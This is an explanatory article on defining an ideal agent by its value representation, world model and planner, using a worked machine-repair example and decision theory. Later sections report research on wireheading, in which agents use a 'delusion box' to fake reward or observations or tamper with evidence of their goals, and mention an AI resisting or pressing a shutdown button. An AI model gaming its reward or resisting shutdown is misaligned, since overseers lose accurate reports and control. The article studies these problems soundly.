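# Specifying an ideal agent by its parts: value representation, world model and planner

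## The three parts of an agent and what "ideal" can mean for them

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that receives observations from its surroundings and responds with actions. An ideal agent does as well as possible by some stated measure, and is a theoretical standard against which other systems can be compared. Many definitions state only the results an ideal agent must achieve. A specification by parts also describes how the agent works. The usual parts are a value representation, which encodes which outcomes the agent prefers; a world model, which predicts what will follow from each possible action; and a planner, which uses the values and the model to choose what to do.

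In *Ideal agent*, a page on the research group Dovetail's wiki, Alex Altair writes that because an agent is a collection of a value representation, a world model and a planner, specifying an ideal agent "boils down to" saying what would make each part ideal. Agent foundations, the field this work belongs to, has few agreed definitions, and in *About this wiki* Altair presents the wiki's statements about agents as opinion.

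### What the parts are for

Dovetail's *Agent* lists five parts: values, a world model, a planner, a boundary between the agent and its environment (everything outside it), and input and output channels that carry observations in and actions out.

Altair's case for the list starts from behaviour. A system that pushes the state of the world towards some target, and would do so in any of a wide variety of environments, needs some way to affect its environment and some way to find out which environment it is in. A sequence of actions that works in one environment will make matters worse in some other. A system that succeeds in both must use its observations to tell them apart and pick suitable actions, so it must have some kind of model.

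Altair calls this an intuitive justification, and it is incomplete. The argument shows only that actions must depend on observations, and a fixed rule linking the two would satisfy that. The claim that reliable success implies an internal model is still a conjecture, which Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes as "pre-formal".

The parts also don't have to be separate pieces. A real system may have a fuzzy boundary, and its world model may be mixed up with its planning. This is one reason to begin with an ideal agent, whose parts are clearly separated. We can then describe a messier system by how far it is from that ideal.

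### The interaction loop

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians new to the subject, sets out the standard notation. Time runs in steps from 1 to N. At step t, the environment is in a hidden state zₜ. The agent receives an observation xₜ, a noisy and partial function of that state, and chooses an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state zₜ₊₁, which depends on zₜ, on aₜ and on chance.

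The history is everything the agent has seen and done so far:

hₜ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A policy, π(a | h), is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action a, given the history h. A policy is deterministic if it always puts all the probability on one action.

The world model is a pair (p, T). The first component, p, gives the probability of each starting state and of each observation in a given state. The second, T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each next state after a given action. Once a policy is fixed, the model assigns a probability to every trajectory τ, meaning a complete record of states, observations and actions from start to finish. One simply multiplies along the record:

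P(τ | π) = p(z₁) · p(x₁ | z₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · T(z₂ | z₁, a₁) · p(x₂ | z₂) · π(a₂ | h₂) · …

The value representation enters as a utility function u(τ), which gives each trajectory a number. The expected utility of a policy is the utility of each trajectory, weighted by its probability and summed:

EU(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · u(τ)

The planner's task is to find a policy for which this sum is as large as possible.

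All the probabilities in the sum come from the agent's own model, which may be wrong. Levine's example is a delivery drone that has a harmless goal but sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address. So a policy can have the highest expected utility under the agent's model but very low expected utility under a more accurate one.

### A repair problem

A small example makes the notation concrete. A machine has stopped working because of either fault A, with probability 0.6, or fault B, with probability 0.4, and the two look alike from the outside. The agent has two steps and can make one repair attempt, which succeeds only if it matches the fault. It can attempt the repair at the first step, or run a test first and attempt the repair at the second. The test identifies the fault correctly 90% of the time, whichever fault is present. A successful repair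 is worth 1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second. If the machine is still broken at the end, the result is worth 0.

| Element | In the repair problem |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Fault A or fault B |
| Observation | At first, only that the machine does not work; after a test, the reading "A" or "B" |
| Action | Repair for A, repair for B, or run the test |
| World model | The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the test's 90% accuracy, and the fact that only a matching repair succeeds |
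| Utility function | 1, 0.9 or 0 |
| Planner | Whatever procedure selects the policy |

(Strictly, the hidden state must also record whether the agent has run the test and whether the machine works, because in Levine's notation observations depend on the state alone.)

In this example, 0.9 is both the accuracy of the test and the value of a late repair, but the two quantities are unrelated. Consider the trajectory in which the fault is A, the agent tests, the reading is "A" and the agent repairs for A. Under a policy of testing first and following the reading, its probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, where 0.9 is the test's accuracy. Its utility is 0.9 because the repair came a step late. Utility depends on the state of the machine and not on the reading, so a repair for the wrong fault earns nothing even when it follows the reading.

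Six deterministic policies always use the repair attempt. Two repair immediately, one for A and one for B. The other four test first and assign a repair to each of the two readings. One of these four always makes the opposite of the repair the test indicates.

### Behaviour and structure

A policy shows ideal behaviour if no other policy achieves a higher expected utility. This definition doesn't depend on how the policy's actions are chosen. Dovetail uses "ideal structure" more specifically, to mean an algorithm that maximises utility "by construction". The algorithm contains a utility function and a world model, and searches for the policy with the highest expected utility according to them.

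The difference is between a function and a way of computing it. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of x + x and 2x, which are equal for every x although one is an addition and the other a multiplication. Similarly, the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps. Russell and Norvig make much the same distinction in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. Their "agent function" is the mapping from everything the agent has perceived to its next action, and their "agent program" is what actually runs on a machine.

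A lookup table can behave ideally without having any of the three parts. In the repair problem, a deterministic policy needs at most three rows: what to do at the start, after the reading "A", and after the reading "B". Somebody who had solved the problem could fill in the best action in each row, and the table would then achieve the maximum expected utility, though it would contain no probabilities, utilities or planning. If fault B then became more common than fault A, an agent with a world model and a planner could change one probability and plan again, but the table contains nothing that could be used to work out whether its actions are still the best ones.

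For larger problems, the table becomes enormous. With |P| possible percepts at each step and a lifetime of T steps, it needs |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ rows. Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at 10¹⁵⁰ entries or more, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. They grant that a table-driven agent does what its designer wants, since it implements the desired agent function, but they object that nobody could build it and that the approach gives no guidance on how to fill in the rows.

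Philosophers know the lookup table from Ned Block's argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers listing every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. A simple machine searches the list for a conversation that begins the way the present one has, and types the next line. Block argues that the machine would reply sensibly to anything but "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

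McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that programmers need not think up the answers. The table might be an optimised version of an intelligent program, produced by automatic rules for transforming code, in which case we can't assume it lacks intelligence. This is a fair objection to Block's conclusion about minds. It is a weaker objection to the point about structure, which requires only that the finished table makes no predictions and compares no outcomes while it runs. The original program would have done any planning beforehand.

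In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) suggests two ways to exclude tables when looking for agents among systems that perform well. The first is to cap the length of a system's description. Long tables would exceed the cap because their number of rows grows exponentially with time. The second is to test the system in more environments, until it meets a history for which a finite table has no row. The cap would not exclude the table in the repair problem, because its three rows are probably shorter than any program that plans. A model and a planner become a shorter way to behave well only when the task is longer or more varied.

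Ideal structure also doesn't guarantee ideal behaviour unless the agent's world model is as good as it should be. Dovetail holds that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, beyond the cases anyone has observed, and that this is why structure matters for safety. But an algorithm that maximises expected utility by construction does so according to its own model. With the drone's map, it would search correctly and still deliver to the highway. This is some support for treating the model as a part with an ideal of its own.

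### An ideal version of each part

One of Dovetail's bets in *Our research agenda* is that an AI system's safety depends largely on general properties of its architecture, including how close that architecture is to an ideal agent's. Measuring this closeness requires a definition that describes the ideal agent's structure, which a standard of performance alone does not do.

Dovetail treats the utility maximiser as the most common model of values. Altair allows a world model to be ideal relative to one environment or to many, and does not require the agent to have learned it in an ideal way. The page does not discuss planning separately, but it cites one complete formal ideal, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which also includes learning.

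The step from parts to whole needs more argument than Altair gives it. For a planner that receives its world model from elsewhere, "ideal" could mean choosing the best action given that model or the best action in the actual world. These actions may differ when the model is wrong.

An older tradition does not specify an agent by its parts. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside both the agent and its environment, as a statement of the designer's problem. They write that some designs may contain an explicit representation of it, "but this is by no means required". On their account, the utility function is a standard for judging the agent, while on Altair's, the agent contains a utility function and acts on it. The two functions can differ, in which case the agent may pursue its own values flawlessly but score badly on the designer's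 function.

### Ideal relative to what

Altair doesn't expect there to be a single ideal agent. One could ask for the ideal computable agent, or for the best agent that maximises utility given a simplified world model. Dovetail leaves open which versions will be useful for AI safety. Even if we only have a ranking of states from worse to better, an ideal process might be one that reaches the top, or one that gets from the bottom to the top in the shortest time.

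Which agent is ideal depends heavily on such choices, as Russell and Norvig's example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares shows. The vacuum cleaner sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Suppose it gets one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, its designer knows the layout, and clean squares stay clean. Then no agent has a higher expected score. If it also loses a point for every move, the same machine does badly, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean. If the dirt can come back, a better agent checks the squares from time to time. And if the designer instead rewards the amount of dirt collected, an ideal agent can dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again.

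A designer who wants one agent for many environments must also decide how much each of them counts. The set of environments in which the agent has to do well is its environment class. Russell and Subramanian give every environment E in the class a probability p(E) and write V(f, E) for the utility that an agent function f achieves there. A perfectly rational agent is then one whose function maximises

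Σ p(E) · V(f, E)

over all possible agent functions. The repair problem fits this form: it is a class of two environments, one for each fault, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. In Levine's formula those numbers belong to the agent's world model, and here they belong to whoever sets the standard. The problem simply stipulates that they agree. In a class containing only machines with fault A, repairing for A at once would be ideal and running the test would waste a step.

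The class can also be too easy. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where a system that always follows the left-hand wall will reach the end every time. It performs as well as any agent could by that measure, without any model of the maze.

Because the standard is an average, an ideal agent can still be unlucky. Someone who has good reason to repair fault A does not fall short of the standard just because the fault turns out to be B. Russell and Norvig use "perfection" to mean getting the best actual result, which would require knowing the outcome in advance. They require a rational agent only to get the best expected result, given what it has perceived and what it already knew.

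The definition of the perfectly rational agent function leaves out the machine that has to compute it. For most tasks no real program can implement that function, because the next observation arrives before the calculation ends. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move in each position but lose on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a bounded-optimal agent as one whose program scores highest among all the programs its machine can run. Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the highest score. In the repair problem, an agent that needs a whole step to work out what to do can never earn the full 1, so the ideal for such an agent has to allow for that delay.

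Requiring only that the agent be computable, with no limit on time or memory, may not pick out an ideal. Altair compares this to the rational numbers below pi, none of which is the greatest. Similarly, there may be computable agents that come closer and closer to an uncomputable ideal, with no best one among them.

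## Choosing the value representation

The simplest way to represent values is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without using numbers. In Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization*, an ordering must rank any two different outcomes and be transitive, so if a is below b and b is below c, then a is below c. In the repair problem, an early repair ranks above a late one, which ranks above a machine that is still broken.

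An ordering is enough to tell whether a process is moving the world in the preferred direction. It is less clear what moving the world that way ideally would mean, and an agent facing uncertainty usually needs more than an ordering to choose its actions.

### Ideal ways to climb an ordering

Dovetail suggests two other ideals for a process, besides reaching the top of the ordering or climbing from bottom to top in the least time. One is to start at the bottom and end at the top, however long it takes, which excludes processes that had little to do because they started near the top. The other is to optimise more than every other process in some fixed class, but this requires a measure of how much a process optimises.

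These definitions can conflict with what the machine's owner wants. Testing first can never reach the top of the ordering, because its best possible outcome is a late repair. Repairing for fault A at once reaches the top with probability 0.6. If "ideal" means most likely to reach the top, the agent should repair at once, even if the owner hardly minds a delay.

We must also choose an end time, because, as *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out, "maximising" an ordering has no clear meaning without one. Suppose we rank only the machine's states, with working above broken. After one step, the machine works with probability 0.6 if the agent repaired it at once and 0 if the agent ran the test. After two steps, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, so the better action depends on the end time. The end time is obvious if the task has a fixed last step, but not if it goes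 on forever.

### Measuring optimisation

The best-known measure of optimisation based on an ordering comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs the ordering and a default probability for each outcome, meaning how likely the outcome would be if nothing were optimising. One adds up the default probability of every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

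OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

The result is in bits. Someone who gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has achieved 2 bits of optimisation, because the default probability of doing at least that well is 1/4.

In the repair problem, suppose the three outcomes are equally likely by default. An early repair then scores 1.58 bits, a late repair 0.58 and a broken machine 0. Repairing at once scores 0.6 × 1.58 = 0.95 bits on average, and testing first scores 0.9 × 0.58, or about 0.53. But with the original utilities, testing first is better, at 0.81 against 0.6. The ranking also depends on the default probabilities. If early repairs had a default probability of 0.5 and late repairs 0.05, testing first would score higher, at 0.78 bits against 0.6.

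MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, give a similar counterexample, in which a guaranteed outcome worth 3 scores fewer bits than an even chance of 4 or 0. They then ask whether a better measure could use a utility function and still differ from expected utility. They list six conditions, including that the measure should rise whenever expected utility rises, be zero when expected utility is unchanged, and not depend on the units of utility. They prove that any measure meeting all six is the expected value of the same utility function, rescaled so that the default scores zero.

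One way to avoid this problem, credited to Scott Garrabrant, is to drop the condition that the measure be an average over outcomes. Garrabrant's measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would achieve an expected utility at least as high. Wasted effort doesn't count toward this measure, but calculating it requires a utility function, so we can't use it to turn an ordering into numbers.

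### Why an ordering is not enough

An ordering settles some choices under uncertainty. In the repair problem, it eliminates four of the six policies that always use the repair attempt. Repairing for B at once gives a 0.4 chance of an early repair, which is worse than the 0.6 chance from repairing for A at once. Testing and then ignoring the reading, or doing the opposite of what it indicates, is also worse than another policy on any scale that respects the ordering. Two policies remain: repairing for A at once, or testing and following the reading.

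To choose between these two, let an early repair be worth 1, a broken machine 0 and a late repair m. Repairing at once has an expected utility of 0.6. Testing first produces a late repair with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9m. It is the better policy if

0.9m > 0.6, that is, if m > 2/3.

The ordering of outcomes implies only that m lies between 0 and 1. If m is 0.9, as it was originally, testing first is better than the alternative, with a score of 0.81 against 0.6. Lowering m to 0.5 leaves the outcomes in the same order but reduces the score for testing first to 0.45, which makes it the worse choice.

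In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an earlier post in the same series, Altair uses this to distinguish agency from optimisation in general. Natural selection can move up an ordering without comparing uncertain prospects. An agent that predicts the results of its actions will face choices such as one between a 70% chance of the second-best state with a 30% chance of the second-worst, and a 60% chance of the best with a 40% chance of the worst. To choose, it needs to know how much better the best state is than the second-best.

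One reader objected that an agent only has to produce an action, and could pick at random between prospects that it can't compare. This is true, but picking at random may give a worse result. If m is 0.9, an agent that picks at random between the two remaining policies gets 0.705 on average instead of 0.81. This is a loss only if m has a correct value, and the usual reason for thinking it does is a theorem about preferences.

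### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states their four axioms as follows:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
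- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u. Levine notes that u is unique except that one can replace it with au + b, where a is positive.

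The axioms show where a number like m could come from. We can ask the owner to compare a guaranteed late repair with a lottery that gives an early repair with probability p and otherwise leaves the machine broken. If the owner's preferences satisfy the axioms, the owner is indifferent at exactly one value of p, and that value is m. By independence, we can replace a late repair with this lottery wherever it occurs. Testing first gives a 0.9 chance of a late repair, so it is as good as a 0.9m chance of an early one. Repairing at once gives a 0.6 chance of an early repair, and the owner prefers the larger of these two chances.

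The scale of the utilities is arbitrary. If we multiply the utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 by 10 and add 5, they become 15, 14 and 5. Testing first now scores 13.1 and repairing at once scores 11, so the agent still tests first. Only the ratios of differences between utilities matter. In this example, a late repair is nine tenths of the way from a broken machine to an early repair on either scale.

Utility in this sense represents preferences, not an amount of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with an older, hedonic concept, explaining that after Frank Ramsey in 1926 and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, theorists took preferences as basic and constructed the utility function to reflect them.

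For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that an agent contains a utility function. Dovetail describes it as purely behavioural, and says it covers only a collection of separate choices, not behaviour over time. A large table of choices between lotteries could satisfy all four axioms. The theorem also doesn't limit what an agent values, so someone who wants the machine to stay broken can satisfy the axioms equally well. A utility function is enough to represent preferences that satisfy the axioms, but a designer must still decide which outcomes the function covers and whether the agent's preferences should satisfy the axioms.

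### Do preferences have to be complete?

A common argument for the axioms is that an agent that violates them can be exploited. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with its original item and less money. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favour agents that behave as if they maximise a utility function. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) examines whether such arguments can support expected utility theory. In a money-pump argument, an otherwise rational agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

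Thornley objects that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Neither that theorem nor Savage's, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, involves exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern policies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Reaching the conclusion about exploitation requires a separate argument for completeness.

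Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent always has to choose something, because it rules out one of the two ways to lack a preference between X and Y. An indifferent agent regards X and Y as equally good, so any small improvement to X makes it prefer X. If the agent instead has a preferential gap, it doesn't regard them as equally good, and it may still lack a preference after the improvement. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg.

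The repair problem shows the same difference in numbers. Suppose the owner knows only that m is between 0.5 and 0.9, and prefers one plan to another only if it is better for every m in this range. Testing first is then worth between 0.45 and 0.81, and repairing at once is worth 0.6, so the owner prefers neither. With a better test that is right 91% of the time, the range becomes 0.455 to 0.819, and the owner still prefers neither. An owner who was sure that m was exactly 2/3 would be indifferent between the plans with the original test, but would prefer testing first with the better one.

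Gustafsson discusses a money pump for completeness that Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Let A be repairing at once, B testing first, and A⁻ repairing at once with a worse tool that succeeds 55% of the time. The owner prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between B and each of them. The owner can therefore swap A for B, and then B for A⁻, without violating these preferences. After both swaps, the owner has A⁻, which is strictly worse than A.

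Thornley replies that these preferences don't require the agent to make both swaps either. The agent can follow the rule of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it would keep B and refuse A⁻. Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can work out what it would choose later.

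Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, discuss a different argument, from a colleague they call Nate, that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them by making commitments or modifying themselves. For example, suppose there are two machines. Machine 1 has the usual numbers, and the current plan is to repair it at once. Machine 2 has fault A with probability 0.75, so repairing it at once is worth 0.75, but the current plan is to test it first. An agent that changes a plan only if the change is better for every m between 0.5 and 0.9 will change neither plan on its own. Yet switching both plans together is better by 0.15 whatever m is. An agent that commits to making both switches will behave as if m were some number between 0.67 and 0.83.

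*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) presents theorems against the claim that preferential gaps lead agents into strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative. In the two-machine case, the loss comes from considering each change separately. An agent that plans for both machines at once can see that the double switch is better and choose it without settling on a value for m. Its choices on this occasion might be consistent with m = 0.7, but that would not show that it had adopted 0.7 and would use it again.

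Incomplete preferences may still have a drawback. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) considers the principle that if one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't prefer the other one. It argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle violates transitivity, and that the money pump against intransitive preferences is the more serious one. This bears directly on Thornley's defence, which assumes that strict preferences are transitive.

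The exploitation argument therefore gives a reason to avoid some ways of acting on incomplete preferences, but it doesn't show that an ideal agent must have complete ones. Petersen explains that Thornley's proposal for an AI that willingly shuts down at the press of a button relies on incomplete preferences. If the AI found shutting down and continuing equally good, any small change could tip it towards resisting the button or pressing it itself. The rest of this account uses a single utility function because most formal work does, including AIXI.

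### What the utility function takes as input

A designer who settles on a utility function must still decide what it is a function of. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts agents by this choice. A paperclip maximiser assigns utility to states of its environment. An agent that values seeing a high score in a video game assigns it to observations, as does a person who would willingly enter a perfect virtual reality. A robot that only wants to twitch assigns it to actions. The types can be mixed, as in a person who tries to improve the world but refuses to lie while doing so. (An agent can also value its own inner states, such as freedom from pain, which requires it to model itself.)

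Suppose the machine in the repair problem has a status light that is normally green when the machine works and red when it doesn't. The designer could then write the utility function in at least five ways:

| Input | What earns utility in the repair problem |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | A score that the owner enters after inspecting the machine |
| Observations | Seeing a green light |
| History | A particular sequence of actions and readings, such as testing before repairing |
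| World state | The machine working |
| State of the agent's model | The part of the model that represents the machine being true to "working" |

A reward signal is convenient because the designer doesn't have to define a good outcome in advance. The owner can recognise one and enter a score. But the design assumes that rewards from the environment accurately indicate what the agent should do, and Hibbard (2011) remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* that this is already significant knowledge about an environment. AIXI uses a reward signal, which is a fixed part of what it observes.

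Reward as a value representation is different from reward in training. In reinforcement learning, developers score an agent's actions and adjust the agent to score higher. Levine warns against assuming that the trained agent will have reward as its utility function. It often doesn't, especially in situations unlike those in training. A developer who says that a system "maximises reward" might mean that reward shaped the system or that the system pursues reward, and only the second meaning describes its value representation.

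An agent can always calculate a utility function defined over its observations, even if its model of the world is poor or changes completely. But such a function must give the same utility to two situations that look the same, so a green light on a broken machine is worth as much as a green light on a working one. In Dovetail's *Values*, Altair calls this kind of value structure consistent but "fairly impoverished".

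A function of the whole history is more general. It can include reward and observations as special cases, and it can also depend on the agent's actions, so it could reward an agent for keeping a promise or for working in the right order. But without further restrictions, it hardly constrains behaviour. For any deterministic policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which every action follows the policy and 0 to all others. Even the policy of always making the opposite repair to the one the test indicates is therefore ideal for some function. A function of the history also can't depend directly on anything hidden. Levine's utility function can, because it takes complete trajectories, which include the hidden states.

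Designers usually care about world states. A machine's owner wants it to work, whatever colour the light is. But an agent has no direct access to the state of the world, so it can only use its model to estimate a value function defined over world states. Dovetail concludes that an agent's values must ultimately be specified in terms of its world model, which will typically be a much simplified and lossy version of the world. If the model is wrong, it may be unclear what value the agent's function assigns to the actual state, and parts of the function may lose their meaning if the model later changes.

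### Agents that alter their own observations

The weakness of reward and observations becomes serious once an agent can control what it observes. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and a short program to the box, and the box uses the program to turn the environment's real output into what the agent observes. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

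They consider four agents, all of which plan ideally over a mixture of possible environments and differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future:

- A reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation.
- A goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 when its observations satisfy some goal, and prefers to reach the goal sooner.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly.
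- A knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility the more environments its observations have ruled out, weighted by how probable those environments were at the start.

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that such a box exists, so let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward it expects from working honestly in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if we assume that honest work would earn the full 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

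P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.81 on average, this happens once P exceeds 0.84. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to make P as high as needed.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" argues that a goal-seeking agent with a delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations, will program the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies its goal, as long as this is quicker than actually achieving the goal. A prediction-seeking agent will make the box output something perfectly predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid using the box constantly, because it can't learn anything more about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself.

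These are arguments, not full proofs, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge. Their argument for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect, but do not prove, that the learning version would act similarly. Hibbard also points out that knowledge-seeking is a very specialised goal. It is of little help to someone who wants a machine repaired. The argument about reward is much harder to avoid, because it assumes only that the agent can produce its own reward. If our repair agent values a green light and can switch it on by hand at the first step, doing so is worth 1, while testing first is worth 0.81.

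### Defining utility on the agent's model

Hibbard's solution is to have the agent infer a model of the environment from its history and then calculate utility from the state of the model. Let q be the single most probable model given the history h, and let z be a possible sequence of hidden states in that model. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where the sum is over all z. This is still a function of the history, but it depends on what the history implies about things the agent can't see.

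To test the idea, Hibbard describes an environment with three hidden variables, each either true or false. The agent can observe two of them. It gets utility 1 whenever one of its actions matches the third, and 0 otherwise. The variables follow a regular pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips. The agent can also overwrite both its observations with values of its own, which gives it a simple delusion box.

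Hibbard shows that once the agent has learned this model, it won't overwrite its observations. With no information about the third variable, the agent would match it half the time. To do better, it must infer the variable from the two it can see, and it has to keep observing them because of the random flips. The agent's model predicts that overwriting the observations would make its guesses worse, so overwriting has a lower expected utility. In the repair problem, a model-based agent would similarly predict that switching on the green light by hand leaves the machine broken, so it would value that trick at 0 and testing first still at 0.81.

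Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates this only through examples, not for a broad class of agents. The incentive also depends on randomness in the environment. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it loses this reason to keep them accurate.

A greater difficulty is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. This isn't a problem in chess, where the designer can supply the complete model. In the physical world, the designer has to describe something and rely on the agent to find it in whatever model it learns. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to identify both John Smith and health. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or has to keep learning. With no prior knowledge of the environment, the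 designer can't define such a function at all, although Hibbard argues that the designer couldn't define a good function of observations either.

The agent's model also has to be accurate. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts this but replies that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair reply when comparing model-based utility with reward, but a model-based value representation is still only as good as the world model.

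Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result in their own framework. They separate the underlying state of the world from any delusion that affects what the agent observes. An agent whose utility depends only on the underlying state has no incentive to delude itself, while a utility function based on observed reward "strongly endorses" delusion. (Hibbard told them that model-based utility functions are different in spirit from theirs.)

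They also identify a problem that remains after defining utility on the world's state has removed the incentive to fake success. An agent that is uncertain about its utility function and treats reward as evidence of what it is might tamper with that evidence so that it points to a function that is easier to satisfy. If the repair agent weren't sure whether its owner wanted the machine repaired or merely switched off, it could gain by arranging to receive evidence that the owner wanted it switched off.

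### When no policy is best

So far we have assumed that some policy has the highest expected utility. In the repair problem this must be true, because there are finitely many deterministic policies. Over an infinite future, whether such a policy exists depends on the utility function.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from reward to a much wider class of utility functions and gives a simple cautionary example in which no policy is best. An agent has two actions, "wait" and "stop". The first time it stops, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. It never receives anything else, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Stopping at step 2 earns 0.5, at step 10 it earns 0.9 and at step 100 it earns 0.99. Stopping one step later is always better, but waiting forever earns 0, so policies can get as close as we like to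 a reward of 1 without reaching it.

Requiring the utility function to be continuous excludes such cases. (This is not the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, which concerns changes in probability.) The first n steps of an infinite history can continue in many ways, and these continuations have a range of utilities. The function is continuous if, for every infinite history, this range shrinks to the utility of that history as n grows. What happens in the very distant future can then make only a very small difference to utility.

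The reward of 1 − 1/t violates this condition for the history in which the agent waits forever. Waiting forever has a utility of 0, but however long the agent has waited, it could still earn almost 1, so the range of possible utilities never shrinks.

Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. The agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, so the space of histories is compact, and a continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum. Discounting is one way to ensure continuity. If an agent earns a reward of 1 − 1/t for stopping at step t, and the designer multiplies that reward by 1/2ᵗ, stopping at step 2 is worth 0.125 and stopping at step 3 is worth about 0.083. The values keep falling after that, so the best policy is to stop at step 2. The discount makes the problem solvable, but only by giving the agent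 a specific degree of impatience.

### Histories that end

When an agent considers a very wide range of possible environments, some of its hypotheses predict observations up to a certain step and then predict nothing. In AIXI, each hypothesis is a program, and there is no general way to identify and remove the programs that stop producing output. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter ask what utility the agent should assign to the missing probability.

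One common interpretation is that the history ends, as if the agent had died. In one example, an environment has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the history has a 1/2 probability of ending before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

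An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step t only if the history has survived t risks, which has probability 1/2ᵗ. Its value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

So action 1 is better if a history that ends is worth only the rewards already received.

Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent's beliefs then correspond to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. They evaluate a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, which they calculate with the Choquet integral.

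In the example, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step. This adds 1/2ᵗ × (1 − 1/2ᵗ) for each step t, or 2/3 in total, which raises the value of action 2 to 4/3 and makes it better than action 1. A third approach is to ignore hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. Action 2 would then appear to give a reward of 2 at every step with no risk.

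| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
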